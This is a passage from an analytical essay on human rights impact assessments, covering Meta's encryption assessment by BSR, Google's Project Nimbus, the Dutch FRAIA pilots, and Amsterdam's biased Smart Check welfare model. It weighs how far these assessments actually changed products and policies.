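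| No further action | 1 | Keep looking for an acceptable way to scan messages on users' devices |

Meta's *Independent Assessment* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the replies, gives the same totals. Meta's definition of "implementing" includes steps it had already taken, so these totals can overstate how much BSR changed. For instance, BSR advised against forcing users to link their accounts on different apps, and Meta replied that it did not do this and had no plans to. BSR advised keeping banned users from returning, and Meta cited its existing rules. Meta also marked as "implementing" a condition on encrypting Messenger Kids, although it had not yet decided whether to encrypt that app.

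Accepting a recommendation "in part" can conceal a refusal of its main point. Meta wrote that it did not consider third-party audits "appropriate or effective" and would assess its software internally. The recommendation was meant to bring outside scrutiny, so Meta accepted only the less demanding part.

The only recommendation Meta refused outright concerned client-side scanning, in which software on the user's device checks messages for prohibited content, such as known images of child abuse, and reports matches. BSR opposed using existing versions because they would weaken encryption and intrude too far on privacy, but it wanted Meta to keep investigating methods such as homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it. Meta replied that people rely on nobody else being able to infer what a message says, and that any such scanning would break that promise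 however good the mathematics. Because Meta published its reasons, others can judge this disagreement about principle, and a child protection group that wants more research can quote BSR's advice against the company.

It is hard to tell how far BSR influenced Meta's precautions. Meta announced its approach to safety on encrypted services in December 2021, just as BSR was finishing its main work, and says that BSR's proposals are "broadly consistent" with it. BSR may have influenced the approach during two years of interviews and drafts, or it may have endorsed what Meta's staff had already designed.

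Meta's clearest new commitments are to carry out two further assessments, one of communication between its messaging apps and one of whether its complaints process meets the UN's criteria. Neither changes the product, though both could lead to design changes later.

### Advice that Google did not follow

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including the military. Google did not publish its assessment, and journalists learned about it from internal documents. The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations* described the documents in December 2024.

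About three months before Google signed, BSR gave it three main pieces of advice:

- Withhold AI and machine learning tools from the military and other sensitive customers. Google had done this in other countries, but the documents say that it did not do so in Israel.
- Write Google's AI principles into the contract, so that Israel would agree not to use the services for surveillance or weapons. The Israeli government did not accept this.
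- Check that customers used the services as intended. An internal Google report expected "very limited visibility" into that use.

The internal report described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025) gives a reason the advice had so little effect. Under the terms of the tender, Google could not restrict which services and information the government moved to its cloud, and customers could use the services for any purpose legal under Israeli law. A later internal report added that Israel could extend the contract to as long as 23 years and that Google would have little ability to leave.

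Whether Google kept any control is disputed. The New York Times reports that Israel gave Google the right to suspend customers who broke its terms of service or acceptable use policy. But a lawyer at Israel's Finance Ministry told reporters that under the tender Google could not end the service. The Intercept reports that a confidential amended policy governs the services. Google says that its normal terms apply, that Nimbus is not directed at sensitive or classified military work relevant to weapons or intelligence, and that it reviews such contracts through a consistent process.

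The celebrity tool and Nimbus are useful to compare because BSR advised Google's cloud division on both, before launch or signature. Google could write the celebrity tool's rules itself, and a stricter list of celebrities probably cost it few sales, whereas the customer wrote the rules for Nimbus. Google expected about $525 million from the defence ministry between 2021 and 2028, around two-fifths of the revenue it forecast from the contract. BSR wanted to withhold only some tools, so following its advice would have put only part of that money at risk, but Google might also have lost the tender.

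Assessing early is therefore not enough. By the time BSR advised on Nimbus, Google could only accept the terms or decline to bid, and the people who would decide were also responsible for sales. A vendor could face the same choice if a transit authority's tender entitled the authority to use the station software for any lawful purpose. The vendor's HRIA team would need to read the tender before the sales team started on the bid, and the company would need to have already decided which terms it would refuse.

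### The Dutch pilots

The Netherlands has tried to make rights assessments routine in government. Utrecht University developed the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch) for the interior ministry in 2021. It is a long list of legal, technical and ethical questions for a multidisciplinary team to discuss. The team also weighs the algorithm's benefits against its effects on rights, which a human rights impact assessment in the Danish Institute's style does not do.

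*FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) reports on 15 pilots, nearly all in government bodies, including the tax administration, several cities and the military police. The standard format was five hours, usually spread over two or three days. Participants who had been sceptical said afterwards they were pleasantly surprised. They valued hearing from colleagues in other fields and felt more aware of rights.

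It is much less clear whether any algorithm changed. Almost all the organisations brought an algorithm they had already built or were using. In some pilots the team found no interference with rights but uncovered ethical problems serious enough to send the case back to those responsible. One participant said the discussions had revealed things the organisation had to act on. Straatman and colleagues do not report what anyone did next. The university usually did not have access to the completed forms, and the pilots were meant to promote the tool and collect feedback on it.

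The organisations had also volunteered. Too few municipalities applied, so the organisers invited other bodies. Straatman and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers were already motivated and that organisations were less likely to put forward a very risky or controversial algorithm. Some of them had also helped to develop or run the FRAIA, so favourable comments from participants are weak evidence of its effects.

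Doing the assessment earlier also has a drawback. An outside developer complained that in a preliminary phase many things are not yet clear enough to answer the questions properly. This is an example of the Collingridge dilemma, and spreading the sessions over the stages of development would ease it.

In the Government of the Netherlands' *FRAIA in Action* (2024), Straatman says that the assessment "often remains an one-off exercise". She considers Rotterdam a better model because the city screens every algorithm for whether it needs a FRAIA and makes a named person sign off on the results. This makes someone accountable for ignored findings, but it does not prove that Rotterdam's algorithms are better.

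The ministry commissioned an evaluation of the tool from Hooghiemstra & Partners, and version 2, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (2026), came out in February 2026. Its flowchart begins with the organisation's reasons for wanting the algorithm, and this version explains how the tool relates to the AI Act, as the pilot teams had asked. A similar study of what organisations changed in their algorithms would be more useful than another survey of how participants felt about the sessions.

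### What stopped Smart Check

Amsterdam is a better test, because the city gave outsiders several versions of its welfare screening model and ran tests for them on real data. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker decides whether an investigator should look into the application. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home unannounced, yet more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the caseworker's first screening. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations.

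Amsterdam assessed the model extensively. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register, the Dutch government's public list of algorithms, names a data protection impact assessment, a fundamental rights and algorithm impact assessment (FRAIA), a separate AI assessment and an ethics guide. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the model.

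Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the city's plan to use a model to assess benefit applications in the autumn of 2021. After the council criticised the plan, the city cut the number of variables and removed some that could cause bias, such as age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input on the model's design and use. This is true of the variables, but the paper omits the council's main recommendation, which was to stop.

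The next design change followed a test in 2022, when the city found that the model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. The city gave some past cases more weight in the training data and others less, which removed most of that gap.

The correction failed on live applications. In the 2023 pilot, the model flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the bias had reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than other people. The model probably flagged too many people because over half of its training cases deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of real applicants.

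In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. Some staff had wanted about another year to improve the model. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. He also had to consider that the national government had resigned in 2021 after officials wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

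The formal assessments let Smart Check through, and the pilot's results and a politician's judgement stopped it. The assessments may still have contributed. The city promised in the register to monitor fairness during the pilot, and the team knew that uncorrected bias would end the project. Not all agencies run such tests. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested its welfare model for bias against vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. But a city anxious to avoid another scandal might have run the tests without a FRAIA.

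Better assessments would not have removed the need to choose what counts as fair. The original model gave these results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had been flagged wrongly | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality by the measure in the top row and unfair to Dutch people by the other. When groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, narrowing the gap between them on one measure generally widens it on another. The city chose the measure in the top row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Reweighting the data for nationality also made the model less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked. Somebody accountable to voters has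 to make such choices, though an assessor can set them out.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, thought the city had used every tool that responsible AI experts recommend on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". On his view, the council's objection should have ended the project in 2022, before the city spent more on it and ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. The opposing argument also has force. Cancelling the model protected applicants from its errors, but Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, who are also biased. The city's own analysis found that they are biased against women and Dutch nationals.

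The public register marks Smart Check as out of use, but the entry still includes two claims made before the pilot: that the model treats groups more equally than the old process, and that it chooses cases better than staff do. The entry links to the DPIA but not to the FRAIA, so readers cannot follow a link to check whether the team had foreseen what went wrong.

### What companies choose to publish

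BSR says in *Human Rights Assessments in the Decisive Decade* that most of its assessments for technology companies are unpublished. Before outsiders see anything, companies choose which products or countries to assess and which results to release.

Ranking Digital Rights, a group that scores technology companies on their human rights policies, credits Meta for publishing its country assessments and the one on encryption. It finds Meta less open about targeted advertising and algorithms, which are central to how Meta makes money and what its users see. Meta published the Myanmar and encryption assessments in full, but BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) refers only to executive summaries for Cambodia, Indonesia and Sri Lanka. Meta called publishing the encryption report an "exceptional disclosure".

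Selective publication can badly distort how often assessments appear to change products. Suppose a company commissions 20 assessments and six of them change a product. If it publishes three of those six and one of the other 14, readers will see a success rate of 75%, while the true rate is 30%. Without the leaks about Nimbus, Google's record would look much better.

The bias can also make HRIAs look less effective than they are. A company that abandons an unannounced product because of an HRIA has little reason to reveal that the product existed, so outsiders would rarely hear of the cases that would be the strongest evidence for HRIAs. Nobody can correct for both kinds of missing case without knowing how many assessments there were.

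A company could solve much of this without publishing confidential reports by listing every assessment with its date, its subject and one of a few results, such as "changed", "unchanged" or "dropped". An independent audit could check the list, but companies may resist that too. In 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, recommended that shareholders vote against an independent audit of how it determines whether customers' surveillance or military uses contribute to harm in conflict zones. Its board argued that existing oversight was enough.

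The company cases are also dated, since all four began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google could limit celebrity recognition to a list because the tool does one thing. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot has no such list and would have to turn an assessment's advice into training, usage rules and limits on what the system can access. Researchers are still working on how assessments should adapt. Yang reports that Betsy Popken and Vyoma Raman of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, spoke at the Global Network Initiative's recent meeting on the subject.

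### Influence that leaves no record

Defenders of HRIAs reply that counting design changes misses most of the benefit. An engineer who has spent an afternoon with a human rights specialist may ask better questions about the next product without anyone recording the reason. In *Respecting rights*, Google writes that the celebrity assessment left various teams with more human rights capacity and encouraged product managers to think about problems in a new way. The Dutch participants said something similar about their sessions.

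Human rights impact assessments could plausibly influence designs informally, because an idea raised in a design meeting is easy to adopt and seldom needs a formal recommendation. This argument is also convenient for companies and consultants, because it lets them call an assessment successful whether or not the design visibly changes.

Google's decision on Nimbus is one test of the claim. About 15 months after the celebrity tool launched, when Google's cloud division was considering the contract, its lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants warned that the services could be linked to human rights violations, including in the West Bank. Google signed anyway, with its cloud chief personally due to approve the bid and its risks, according to The Intercept. Earlier assessments may well have helped staff recognise such risks, but this informal influence does not give them the authority to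 stop a sale.

Better evidence would come from dated records that companies already keep. These would show whether product teams had started to request assessments earlier without a manager's instruction, or had dropped features from early drafts for documented human rights reasons. Routine reviews produce such records, so BSR's recommendation that Meta build human rights checks into its privacy reviews is especially important. Meta agreed only to assess whether that was feasible. Its plan to automate most of its risk assessments would leave fewer conversations in which a reviewer could change a colleague's mind.
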